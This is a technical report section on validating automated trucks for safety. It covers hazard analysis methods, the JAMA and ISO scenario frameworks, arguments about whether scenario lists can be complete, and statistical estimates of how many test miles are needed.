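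STPA leads to all three safeguards. The "engage" command was given at the wrong time, and the steering command was too late and too sharp. Seventeen months before the crash, Becker and colleagues had listed a lane change in which "the lateral adjustment is executed too late". They considered other causes, such as a slow update of the map of free space, and did not mention an old command remaining in memory. But a rule to discard old commands blocks the failure whatever the cause, so the analysts did not need to foresee this bug.

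Test driving was a slow way to find the problem. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) reports that TuSimple described the crash as the first on-road incident it was responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing. It is less clear whether the company's engineers had missed the problem when analyzing the design or had found it and not acted. According to Koopman, TuSimple had stated publicly that it followed both ISO 26262 and the forerunner of ISO 21448. After the crash, it grounded its fleet and changed the system so that nobody could engage it unless the computers were fully working. The truck regulator FMCSA closed its investigation without a penalty, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

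### What the drawing leaves out

The STPA questions cover nearly everything that can be wrong with one command. They cover whether it is given, whether it suits the situation, and when it starts and ends. But the analysts have to supply the situations themselves. If nobody includes flat debris the colour of the road, the table will omit it. Each method's list is complete only relative to the model behind it, so an FMEA can likewise miss failures because a part was left out, and a fault tree because a branch was.

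Refining the model does not solve the problem. Becker and colleagues show how one general event, a camera missing faint lane markings, splits into several specific ones, such as raised reflective markers, unusual markings, a change from asphalt to concrete, and short markings in a work zone. They leave the list open and conclude that any analysis is unlikely to capture every triggering event, especially as the descriptions get more specific.

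So these methods can list a finite set of failure categories. They can't list every concrete event, which depends partly on cataloguing traffic situations, and they don't estimate how much the analysts missed.

### Parts that nobody specified

The methods also assume that engineers can describe what each part is supposed to do. For the highway chauffeur's lane-finding software, the researchers could name steps that might go wrong, such as detecting an edge or fitting a straight line to it. A neural network trained to find lanes has no such steps in its design, which is a very large set of numbers. An FMEA would list a wrong answer as a failure without identifying its cause.

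Drawing on the definitions in ISO 21448, the Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) separates an insufficient specification from insufficient performance. When a conventional part fails, engineers can usually tell which one caused it. When a perception network misses the tread, they often can't, because they lack a full specification to compare the network with.

A slight change in the input to such a network can also change its output significantly, as Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?*. Engineers who test the network on one strip of rubber therefore learn less about the next strip than they would with a simple sensor. They can prove some narrow properties of networks, but no one has managed to define "recognises all dangerous debris" precisely.

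Road-test reports suggest how much of the problem lies in these parts, though they cover cars rather than trucks. Khan and colleagues sorted the reasons automated cars being tested in California in 2022 and 2023 stopped driving themselves or had a human take over. Among the known causes, prediction accounted for about 24%, planning for 21% and perception for 17%. Developers rely most on machine learning in these areas, although the categories also include conventional software. The shares are rough because testers gave a distinct description in only 4% of the reports.

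Engineers can still analyse what surrounds a network. They can specify its inputs and outputs, limit the steering it can command and compare its outputs with data from another sensor. A limit on sideways acceleration prevents a violent swerve even if nobody knows why the planner commanded it. But no steering limit will help if the network fails to detect an obstacle, because a command to drive straight on is within the limit.

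### The open world or the network

Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from the truck maker MAN and from Mercedes-Benz, argue that people blame AI for too much of the difficulty, and that a major share comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation. They give the example of a pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles. If the developers never specified that hidden areas may contain people, the vehicle may pass too fast to stop, whether its software is hand-written or learned. The first step in fixing this is to describe the required behaviour better, because engineers need that description to derive requirements for a network, for example that its training data must include labelled hidden areas.

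The opposing view, attributed to Koopman, is that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The Vee is the traditional V-shaped plan for a safety project. On the way down, engineers break the requirements for the vehicle into requirements for each part. On the way up, they test each part, and then the whole, against those requirements. Careful work on the way down gives them good reason to expect a safe system before testing starts, so the tests only have to confirm it. With a learned component, engineers can trace the requirements down only as far as the training data, so much more of the evidence for safety has to come from the tests.

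Both problems are real, and either can occur without the other. Hand-written software with a 15-centimetre threshold for debris would still miss the 8-centimetre tread, which supports Nolte and colleagues' view. But even if the developers listed every object that could lie on the road, a network trained on the whole list might still miss one of them in low sun, and analysing the drawing would not reveal which one. Nolte and colleagues accept that networks bring their own risks, so the disagreement is largely about how much each problem matters.

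The proportion may be closer to Koopman's view for trucks than for robotaxis. A truck that runs only on a few mapped highways meets fewer kinds of situations than a car in a city, but its perception network is just as hard to inspect.

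## Listing traffic situations, and whether the list can be complete

Methods that start from a truck's design depend on analysts to think of the traffic situations. Another approach starts from the road and lists the situations first. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) makes the strongest claim that such a list can be finite. The committee behind it includes engineers from the truck makers Hino, Isuzu and UD Trucks, and from Toyota, Honda and Nissan.

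The committee accepts that the combinations of weather and traffic are effectively infinite. It therefore lists the ways something can disturb the driving, and argues that physics keeps that list finite.

PEGASUS, a German research project, started from data instead, sorting recorded traffic and accidents into types of scenario. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association objects that such a catalogue depends on how much data people have collected, and that recordings of vehicles' paths often don't show why a sensor missed something. The association builds its own list from theory, then uses recordings to look for gaps and supply numbers.

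The international standard for limited-access highways, ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), has a similar structure. It applies to goods vehicles as well as cars. Its annexes cover critical scenarios for traffic, perception and vehicle control, but they are informative, so a developer doesn't have to use them. A regulator can apply the same scenarios to different manufacturers' systems, but the scenarios leave out anything specific to one system, such as the limits of its machine learning or a random hardware fault. ISO leaves those to methods that start from the system's design.

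### Three steps of driving

The Japanese framework splits driving into perception, decision and operation, each with its own disturbances.

| Step | What can disturb it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Anything that weakens, hides or imitates a sensor's signal | A large truck's radar echo drowns out the motorcycle beside it |
| Decision | The road layout and the movements of other road users | A car cuts in |
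| Operation | Forces on the vehicle's body or tyres | A gust hits the trailer on a wet bend |

For perception, the committee sorts the causes by whether they arise in the vehicle and its sensors, in the surroundings, or in the object the sensor has to find. It then works out how each cause can spoil a signal. The table for radar alone has more than a hundred causes, including ice on the sensor, a metal joint in the road and a swarm of insects. When several causes spoil the signal in the same way, testers can pick one to stand for the others, provided they make it at least as severe as anything the vehicle will meet. This reduces an endless variety of objects and weather to a finite list. The strip of tyre tread, for example, is a "fallen object", and its black rubber is one of many things that weaken a lidar's return.

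For operation, the framework counts a vehicle as controllable if it uses up to 75% of its tyres' available grip. This works poorly for trucks. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75, the rule allows a sideways acceleration of 0.56 g. The rigid truck in the earlier rollover calculation tips at 0.5 g, so the rule would still count it as controllable after its inner wheels had lifted off the road. The framework's crosswind example also fits trucks poorly, because it compares a sedan with a minivan, and an empty trailer has far more side area for its weight than either.

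### The 58 combinations

The disturbances to the automated vehicle's decisions come from other road users. The framework combines the road layout, the automated vehicle's manoeuvre, and the position and movement of one other vehicle. It keeps only the possible combinations in which the other vehicle could get in the way.

| Road layout | Own manoeuvre | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Open stretch | Keep lane or change lane | 16 |
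| Merge | Keep lane or change lane | 12 |
| Exit or fork | Keep lane or change lane | 12 |
| Intersection | Go straight or turn | 18 |
| Total | | 58 |

On a highway without intersections, 40 of the listed traffic situations remain. Some of these involve oncoming vehicles. On a road with a central barrier, that happens only when someone drives the wrong way, so fewer than 40 are everyday situations.

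Each combination covers a few related situations. If the truck is changing lanes, for instance, the other vehicle may be ahead, behind or alongside, and the framework treats left and right as equivalent. Pedestrians have a separate list of eight scenarios, four of them away from intersections. Motorcycles have two extra positions because they can share a lane with the vehicle. Even with these additions, the list for a highway would fit on a page or two.

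### From a cut-in in words to a test with numbers

Number 4 in the matrix is the cut-in. It starts as a functional scenario, a description in words: the truck keeps its lane on an open stretch, and a vehicle from the next lane moves in front of it.

Engineers turn this into a logical scenario by choosing the quantities that matter and giving each a range. For the cut-in, these are the speeds of the two vehicles, the gap between them and the sideways speed of the vehicle cutting in. The ranges depend on the principle, set out by the UN's forum on vehicle regulations in 2019, that automated vehicles must not cause injury accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

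What is foreseeable comes from traffic data. Researchers collect cut-ins with instrumented vehicles and fixed cameras. They keep those in which the other vehicle is slower, the gap is at most 100 metres and no third vehicle is in between. In the Japanese data, the closing speed is related to the gap, but the sideways speed hardly depends on either. The probability of a particular cut-in is therefore roughly

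P(closing speed and gap) × P(sideways speed)

Combinations above some threshold probability count as reasonably foreseeable. Physics doesn't supply the threshold. It depends on what society will accept.

A concrete scenario has exact values, so it can be run as a test. One example in the framework varies five quantities of a cut-in, using coarse steps such as 10 km/h for the speeds. Combining these values gives 28,500 tests, although some make no physical sense. That is more than anyone could drive on a track for just one of the 40 categories, and the values between the steps would remain untested.

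A large fleet could also meet "unforeseeable" cut-ins, those below the threshold, many times a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they make up 1 in 100,000 cut-ins and that a truck meets one cut-in of any kind every ten miles. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would then meet about 20 "unforeseeable" cut-ins a year.

A truck developer would have to collect new data, because car drivers may leave different gaps in front of a truck. The filter also leaves out a car that moves in at the truck's own speed and then brakes hard, because only slower cars qualify as cut-ins. The framework has a separate scenario for a vehicle ahead that brakes, but it assumes a two-second following gap, which the truck no longer has once the car has moved in. A test programme could therefore miss this combination, even though the list includes both cutting in and braking.

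### What a careful driver could have avoided

A crash counts as preventable if an imaginary "competent and careful" driver, who is always alert and obeys the law, would avoid it. Engineers simulate this driver in every version of a scenario, and the automated vehicle has to avoid every crash that the driver avoids.

| Part of the model | Framework's value | Loaded truck |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways drift that counts as a cut-in | 0.375 m | No reason to change |
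| Time to judge it dangerous | 0.4 s | No reason to change |
| Delay before the vehicle slows | 0.75 s | Longer, because air takes time to reach the trailer's brakes |
| Time to build up to full braking | 0.6 s | Longer, for the same reason |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s² | About 0.4 g, or 4 m/s² |

The 0.75-second delay is the one Japanese police and courts commonly use. The 0.774 g figure comes from braking tests with 183 drivers who had taken safe-driving courses, while 67 ordinary drivers managed 0.689 g. The 0.4-second figure has the weakest basis. In a driving simulator, 20 people took about 0.8 seconds to recognise their first cut-in as dangerous and 0.4 the next time, when they were expecting one. The committee chose the shorter time, which makes the standard stricter.

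The driver in the model starts to respond when the two vehicles are two seconds from colliding. If the closing speed is Δv, the gap at that moment is 2Δv. The delay and half of the build-up time use up 1.05Δv of it, and braking at a deceleration a takes a further Δv²/(2a). The crash is avoidable if

1.05Δv + Δv²/(2a) ≤ 2Δv

which means that Δv can be at most 1.9a. In a car, this is about 32 miles per hour. With the loaded truck's brakes it is about 17, even before allowing for the slower air brakes. (The full model also gives the driver some help from automatic emergency braking, which this sum leaves out.) For a truck, then, two seconds is often too late to start responding.

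The two-second following gap has a similar problem. If both vehicles are travelling at 65 miles per hour and the one in front brakes at 1 g, the model's driver needs a gap of about 55 metres in a car, and two seconds gives 58. In a truck, the same driver needs about 105 metres, or 3.6 seconds. That is more than the 60 metres in the earlier cut-in example because the car ahead brakes harder here and the driver reacts more slowly than the truck's software did.

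No truck can pass the test if the model driver has a car's brakes. If the driver is given a truck's brakes instead, more crashes count as "unpreventable" and are excluded from the test, though they are just as deadly for the people in the car. A better solution is to require the truck to keep a gap long enough for its own brakes to stop it, but this only works until another car moves into the gap.

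The model also uses only braking to avoid crashes, since steering can create new dangers for other people. That is a sensible default for a vehicle that can tip over. A different standard applies when the automated vehicle starts the manoeuvre itself, for example by changing lanes. It must not force others to brake or swerve suddenly.

### More than two vehicles

The 58 combinations mostly describe encounters with one other vehicle. The main exception is the cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a slower or stopped one. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats busier situations as sequences of simpler events.

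If the trigger is sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, the automated vehicle has to slow down or move over. The framework divides the space around it into cells, five of which remain available in this case. Each is either empty or occupied, which gives 2⁵ = 32 traffic patterns. Testers then consider which other vehicles might move into the cell the automated vehicle chooses at the same moment, and whether the road has a merge or an exit there.

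The list is still finite, but it grows quickly. A trailer is long enough to have two cars alongside, so a truck might need another cell on each side, which would bring the total to seven cells and 128 patterns. Splitting a situation into steps also assumes that the steps are fairly separate. In dense traffic, several drivers may react to the truck and to one another at once, so no single event is clearly the trigger.

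### Checking the list against accidents

If the matrix is complete, real accidents should fit into it. The committee checked it against three sets of records.

| Records | What fits the traffic matrix |
|---|---|
| German in-depth accident study, controlled-access highways | 6,787 of 7,567 accidents, about 90% |
| NHTSA's crash types for such highways in the United States | 6 of 16 types |
| Japanese collisions between vehicles in 2018 and 2019, all roads | 99.89% of about a million cases |

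The Japanese figure is the most impressive, but it tells us the least about whether the list is complete. The other 0.11% are cases whose records lack detail. The matrix has a box for almost every pairing of direction and manoeuvre, so almost any collision between two vehicles will fit one. The records don't separate merges and exits from other stretches of road, so they can't be used to test the 24 combinations that involve merging or exiting. The check also covers only collisions between vehicles, which excludes trucks that roll over or jackknife on their own.

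The German check is harder to pass, because about 10% of the accidents fall outside the framework's method. Most of the accident codes in this group involve illegal behaviour, such as driving the wrong way or parking on the shoulder, and the others include animals and obstacles on the road. The tyre tread is therefore missing from the traffic matrix, although fallen objects appear in the perception tables. Another 49 accidents, fewer than 1%, involve features of German highways that the Japanese road-design rules don't include.

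The American comparison counts types of crash, not individual crashes, so its 6 out of 16 can't be compared directly with the 90%. According to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, the other ten types mostly involve illegal behaviour or events nobody could prevent. But a truck still has to deal with them. Aurora, for instance, treats a disabled vehicle on the shoulder as an ordinary scenario that its trucks must handle.

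Humans were driving in all three sets of records, as in the truck crash statistics, so accidents that only software would cause are missing or underrepresented.

### What the framework leaves out by definition

The framework sorts events by whether anyone could have foreseen them and whether the vehicle could have prevented the accident.

| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The vehicle must avoid the accident | The vehicle should reduce the harm |
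| **Unforeseeable** | Developers should record it and learn from it | Society has to cope, for instance through insurance |

The evaluation covers only foreseeable and preventable events. This makes it much easier to defend the claim that the list is complete, because if a truck meets an event that isn't listed, that event may have been unforeseeable.

The framework excludes flooding and disaster-level storms, on the grounds that the authorities should restrict speeds or close roads. It also assumes that roads meet their design and maintenance standards, and that operators don't knowingly send vehicles out with worn or underinflated tyres. These are reasonable ways to divide responsibility, but a truck could still reach a flooded stretch before anybody has closed it. With no driver on board, other people have to manage the excluded risks. For example, a technician could check the tyres and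 a dispatcher could watch the weather.

The committee also excludes latent risks, such as a vehicle ahead whose load looks likely to fall. It considers a uniform test inappropriate for these, because a collision is not yet certain and because anticipating them is a matter for competition between manufacturers.

This exclusion is more serious for trucks than for cars. A truck following two seconds behind at 65 miles per hour has only about half the distance it needs to stop. If a heavy object falls from the vehicle ahead and stays where it lands, the truck can't brake in time to avoid hitting it. The truck has to drop back earlier, when the straps on the load ahead start flapping, a stage the framework doesn't test.

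### The argument that no list can be complete

Several years earlier, Poddey, Brade and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch argued from three premises to a much more pessimistic conclusion in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019).

1. An open environment has unlimited features and interactions. Nobody can write them all down, and nobody can tell in advance which ones matter, because that depends partly on the system. Metal structures matter to a radar, for example, while heat is irrelevant unless the vehicle has a sensor that responds to it.

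2. The environment changes. New features and behaviour can appear after the developer has released the system, so a list that was complete on launch day may not stay complete.

3. Every specification is a reduced model of reality. Engineers have to leave things out, and they do so on the basis of assumptions, many of which they never state. If they leave out something relevant at an early stage, refining the specification later will not bring it back.

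Together, these premises imply that a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Tests derived from the same reduced model are likely to leave out the same things, and the system then passes for the wrong reason. Poddey and colleagues call this a "misleading argument" and consider it worse than having no evidence. They recommend that developers write down their assumptions and build monitors that report when an assumption fails, both before and after release.

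The premise about unlimited features is the weakest of the three. There are infinitely many distances between 10 and 100 metres, but a single range covers them all. An endless variety of objects is a problem only if it produces an endless variety of relevant effects. Change is a stronger objection, though broad categories can cover much of it. A new kind of vehicle still belongs in the category of vehicles that can cut in, though it may accelerate at a different rate or reflect radar more or less strongly.

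The premise about reduced models is the hardest to answer because it applies even to situations on the list. For example, the 8-centimetre tread belongs to a listed category, but the truck would still hit it.

### Sorting by effect

One reply is to ignore the causes and list only what can happen to the truck, such as hitting something, leaving its lane or tipping over. Poddey and colleagues themselves accept that engineers can find an arguably complete set of hazardous states at a high level of abstraction.

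But such a list is little help in deciding what to test. "Something is in the lane" covers every piece of debris, but it is too general for an engineer to set up on a track. An engineer could easily set up "a flat, dark strip of rubber at night", but nobody can be sure of having thought of every description that specific. The Japanese committee made this trade-off openly when it divided pedestrians into just two groups, those already in the vehicle's path and those entering it. It explains that finer divisions would make it harder to demonstrate completeness. This puts a person crouching over a tyre tread in the same group as a person walking along the lane, although a camera may recognise one and not the other.

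Sorting causes by their effect works better for sensors than for learned software. If fog and black rubber weaken a lidar's return by the same amount, an engineer can reasonably treat them alike when analyzing the lidar. But the perception network that interprets the return may have been trained on thousands of foggy scenes and very few strips of rubber, in which case the two causes are not interchangeable. The engineer could not learn this from the physics of lidar. ISO acknowledges this gap when it leaves the limits of machine learning to another kind of analysis.

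### Searching for what makes situations dangerous

Another reply is that there are unlimited traffic situations, but only a limited number of factors make them dangerous. Neurohr and colleagues proposed criticality analysis in 2021 to find these factors. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if a situation continues.

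Engineers can measure criticality shortly before a crash, for example by the deceleration a vehicle needs to avoid hitting the one ahead. This is Δv²/(2d), where Δv is the closing speed and d is the gap. A truck closing at 20 miles per hour on a car 20 metres ahead needs about 2 m/s². The loaded truck can brake that hard comfortably on a dry road, but it can brake no harder than that on the slippery one.

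The next step of the analysis is to look for criticality phenomena, which are factors that come before high values and tend to go with them. In city driving, for example, a kindergarten near the road is one such factor, because children may behave unpredictably at pick-up time and drivers more often have to brake hard. On a highway, a comparable factor might be an exit just beyond a crest, where a queue can form out of sight. Researchers can check in recorded traffic whether a suspected factor goes with harder braking.

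The result is meant to be a finite catalogue of abstract scenarios, with an argument that it covers the operational domain. Westhofen and colleagues add an ontology, a formal vocabulary that lets a computer find the phenomena in recordings. They tried it on drone footage of city traffic. The ontology makes the catalogue easier to check for contradictions and prompts engineers to justify each entry.

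Criticality analysis would probably find more than a brainstorming session, and ISO devotes an annex to it. It does not refute the Bosch engineers, because it provides an argument for coverage, which is weaker than a proof, and a factor has to appear in the data or occur to an expert before anyone can test it. The analysis is also deliberately independent of how any particular system works, so it can find that hidden queues are dangerous for everybody, but not that one company's network misclassifies tyre treads as asphalt.

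### Fixed routes and fair weather

Developers can also restrict where and when a truck drives until the list covers the situations it will meet. A truck that runs only on a few mapped highways in fair weather will never meet a roundabout and will seldom meet a child on a scooter. Westhofen and colleagues write that engineers can model a restricted and highly regulated domain such as a highway comparatively quickly, whereas cities are more complex and more open.

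Fixed routes help most with the road itself, because engineers can survey every mile instead of relying on design rules. Under the Japanese design rules, the tightest curve for a speed of 100 km/h has a radius of 380 metres. When the Japanese committee examined map data for highways around Tokyo, it found many places with that speed limit and a radius below 100 metres. On such a curve, the rigid truck from the rollover calculation would tip at about 50 miles per hour, or 80 km/h. A survey of the route would have found all of these curves, which a developer relying on the design rules would have missed.

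A survey of the route can show where the exits are, but not which drivers will swerve across three lanes to reach one, or what will fall off the vehicle in front. Debris, animals and wrong-way drivers all occur on well-mapped highways in good weather. Restricting driving to certain weather works only if changes in the weather are detected in time.

Commercial pressure also pushes developers to widen the domain. Aurora, for example, has grown from one daytime route to ten. Each extension adds new roads and conditions, and the developer has to check whether the existing list covers them.

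## Estimating the failures that no list contains

A developer can check a list of traffic situations by driving its trucks and counting how often they encounter something that isn't on it. If they keep encountering new kinds of situation, the list is incomplete. If they have encountered nothing new for a long time, whatever is missing is probably rare, and the developer can use statistics to estimate how rare.

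### Collecting every sticker

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the coupon collector's problem. The classic version is to work out how many football stickers a child has to buy to own every player. Here, each recorded traffic scene is a sticker, and its category is the player on it.

Suppose a category makes up a fraction p of all scenes. A randomly chosen scene belongs to some other category with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n independent scenes all miss the category is

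(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For a 95% chance of seeing the category at least once, this has to be no more than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn has to be about 3, which gives

n ≈ 3/p

A category that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenes therefore takes about 3,000 scenes to find. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

Hauer and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop collecting data. Engineers sort their recordings into categories, note how common each one is, and add an imaginary category with a frequency they choose. A computer then draws scenes at random until it has every category, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The target is the number of scenes that was enough in 95% of the runs. If the recordings already contain more scenes than that, the engineers can conclude that they would probably have seen a missing category of the chosen frequency.

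One of their examples is an invented highway data set with 50,000 scenes in 45 categories. At 99% confidence, the engineers would need 46,561 scenes to rule out a missing category with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, so they could stop collecting. To rule out one with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, they would have to continue until they had 512,982.

### Three-second scenes on German highways

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to drone footage of traffic on German highways. The researchers cut the footage into three-second scenes, each containing one vehicle and up to eight others around it. They trained a neural network on 9,841 of these scenes to match each scene to the nearest entry in a catalogue. They set the size of the catalogue in advance at 64, 128 or 256 entries,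 although the network used only 253 entries of the largest one.

They then calculated how many scenes a data set needs for 95% confidence that no category above a given frequency is missing:

| Categories | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| The formula 3/p | about 3,000 | about 30,000 | about 300,000 |

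Roßberg and colleagues call their figures approximate because they had to limit the number of simulation runs. The last column is still within about 1% of the formula.

Finer categories need more data because collection has to continue until the rarest one appears. If a category contains one of the 9,841 scenes, its frequency is about 1 in 10,000, and finding it again takes about 30,000 scenes. The first figure for 128 categories is almost exactly that, so the rarest category there probably contained a single scene. In the last column, the imaginary category is much rarer than any known one, so it takes the longest to find however many others there are.

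The results of Roßberg and colleagues conflict less with those of Hauer and colleagues than Roßberg and colleagues think. Hauer and colleagues had concluded that the number of categories hardly matters, which held in their study as long as every known category was more common than the imaginary one. An invented city data set with fifteen very rare categories needed 46,007 scenes instead of 3,000.

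A data set can count as complete under one catalogue and incomplete under another. The 9,841 scenes are more than enough to rule out a missing category at the 1-in-1,000 level if the catalogue has 64 categories, but only a third of what is needed if it has 128.

Nobody has a good way to choose the number of categories. The largest catalogue reproduced new scenes more accurately than the smallest, with an error of 2.7 against 4.4. But catalogue size hardly affected how well the network predicted whether the vehicle would next change lanes or stay in its lane, which it got right about 86% of the time with every catalogue. Having too few categories lumps together situations that a truck should treat differently, but adding more increases the amount of data needed. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, searched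 the literature for a threshold for how much coverage is enough and found none.

The 300,000 three-second scenes in the last column add up to only 250 hours of driving. At 65 miles per hour, a truck would meet a situation that occurs in 1 in 100,000 scenes about once every 5,400 miles. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would meet it about 3,700 times a year. If one in 10,000 of these encounters ended in a fatal crash, this situation alone would cause fatal crashes at a higher rate than large trucks have today from all causes.

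Even this conversion is generous. Roßberg and colleagues chose scenes to make keeping the lane, moving left and moving right about equally common, so the frequencies do not match those of ordinary driving. The scenes also contain only vehicle positions and speeds, so a strip of tyre tread in the lane would not appear. Because the network always picks the nearest existing entry, it would put a completely new kind of scene in an old category.

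### How much is still unseen

The 3/p rule deals with one missing category at a time. Many missing categories, each too rare to rule out, can add up to a large share of what a truck meets. Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate that share:

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁/N

Here N is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If we remove one observation at random, its kind is missing from the remaining data only if it was the sole example, which has probability f₁/N. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about the same.

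In an invented example, a fleet has recorded 2,000 objects lying on the road and sorted them into 40 kinds, 14 of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next object is of a new kind is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. If the fleet meets 10,000 objects a year, it should expect about 70 that belong to no kind on its list, or somewhat fewer if it adds new kinds as it finds them. By the 3/p rule, any single missing kind probably makes up less than 0.15% of objects. If so, the 0.7% must be spread across at least five missing kinds, and perhaps hundreds.

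The estimate is rough because the count of 14 could by chance have been 8 or 20. It also depends on how broad the categories are. If every object has its own category, all 2,000 are unique, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next one will be new. If they all count as "debris", it gives a 0% chance. The estimate also covers only how often the truck will meet something new, not how often it will mishandle it.

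Sorting all these scenes by hand is expensive, so developers want to automate it. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a project of Stanford University and the delivery-robot company Nuro, uses a fixed list of 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human drivers. People label some ten-second clips to train a large vision-language model. That model then labels more clips, which are used to train a small model that takes little compute to run. The results show a developer which listed conflicts its vehicles have rarely met.

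It is less suited to finding unlisted failures. The small model works from data that the vehicle's own perception software has already processed, so if that software mistakes a tyre tread for asphalt, the labels will probably leave the tread out too. The clips also come from moments that the vehicle's sensors mark as interesting, for instance because it braked, and a truck that doesn't detect the tread won't brake for it.

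### Counting miles instead of categories

Developers can avoid the sorting problem by dropping the list and counting only failures. The mathematics is almost the same. If serious failures happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

r ≈ 3/n

Counting events per mile driven covers every way of failing, including those nobody has thought of. Aurora's trucks had driven roughly 500,000 driverless miles by October 2026. If a given type of event has not happened in that distance, its true rate could still be as high as 6 per million miles.

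The usual comparison is with human drivers. NHTSA counted 5,218 large trucks in fatal crashes in 2024, or 1.58 for every 100 million miles that large trucks drove. The limit of 6 per million miles is about 380 times as high. This doesn't suggest that driverless trucks are that dangerous, only that 500,000 miles are far too few to tell. Less serious crashes are more common, so they need fewer miles:

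| Large trucks involved in | Rate per 100 million miles, 2024 | Miles needed without one | Expected in 500,000 miles at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 1.58 | 190 million | 0.008 |
| Injury crashes | 37 | 8.2 million | 0.18 |
| All police-reported crashes | 166 | 1.8 million | 0.83 |

A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take nine and a half years to cover 190 million miles. The required distance is probably longer for highway trucks, because NHTSA's rates cover all roads and include smaller trucks, and highways with a central barrier are safer per mile than most other roads. If the right comparison rate were half as high, the required distance would double.

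Good trucks would also often fail the test. A truck exactly as safe as the average human-driven truck would have only a 5% chance of driving 190 million miles without a fatal crash. A truck with half the human rate of fatal crashes would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74% of the time.

A developer that has a fatal crash during the test can't keep adding miles until the results look good again because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, that would give an unsafe system a second chance to pass by luck. The developer must either change the system and start a new test, or have chosen in advance a method that allows for some failures. A test that permits one fatal crash needs about 300 million miles.

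ISO 21448, the standard on hazards from insufficient design, contains the same formula but does not set a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's worked example uses 67%. At that level, the test distance required for fatal crashes falls from 190 million miles to about 70 million, but one in three trucks exactly at the limit would pass by chance.

### The sums of 2016

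Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, made this kind of calculation famous in 2016. They used the rate for ordinary American traffic at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. That would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing about 96 deaths. The same measurement for large trucks today would take about 6 billion miles.

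Hauer and colleagues cite an estimate from the same year of 6.61 billion kilometres for German highways. Because of these estimates, many engineers concluded that a developer could not prove a vehicle safe before release by test driving alone.

### Getting by with less driving

Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways to reduce the driving needed to measure residual risk. Several break a rare accident into more common steps.

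A truck that brakes hard for no reason kills someone only if a car is close behind, the car hits the truck, and the crash is severe. If the chances of these were 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 (invented numbers), 1 in 10,000 false brakings would be fatal. If this were the truck's only hazard, it could brake falsely 10,000 times as often as large trucks now have fatal crashes without causing more fatal crashes per mile than they do. Testers could check that rate of false braking in about 19,000 miles.

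The reduction is very large, but it depends on the three fractions, which may differ from truck to truck. For example, a truck whose false alarms come mostly from vehicles in the next lane will brake falsely most often in dense traffic, when a car is more likely to be close behind. This approach also requires assigning the other hazards a share of the total, so it still needs a list of hazards.

Another method splits the failure into meeting something and mishandling it:

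failure rate = encounters per mile × probability of failure in an encounter

If trucks meet debris once every 1,000 miles and handle 3,000 pieces without a failure, the rate of debris failures is probably below one per million miles. But collecting 3,000 encounters on the road would take three million miles, as many as it would take to show the same rate without counting encounters. The developer saves miles only by getting the encounters elsewhere, perhaps from recordings made by older trucks, and then has to show that they represent what the new truck will meet. Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to do this when the hardware has changed.

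Backup sensors appear to offer a larger saving. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's system for driving cars in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues put the probabilities of a miss at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is about

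(1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) / 1,002² ≈ 0.000011

or 1 in 90,000. Testing the whole car as a sealed box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the calculation cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

Nearly all of that gain comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Even if no two sensors failed together in the 1,000 encounters, that alone would show only that joint failures happen in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their full method includes a separate study of how failures depend on each other.

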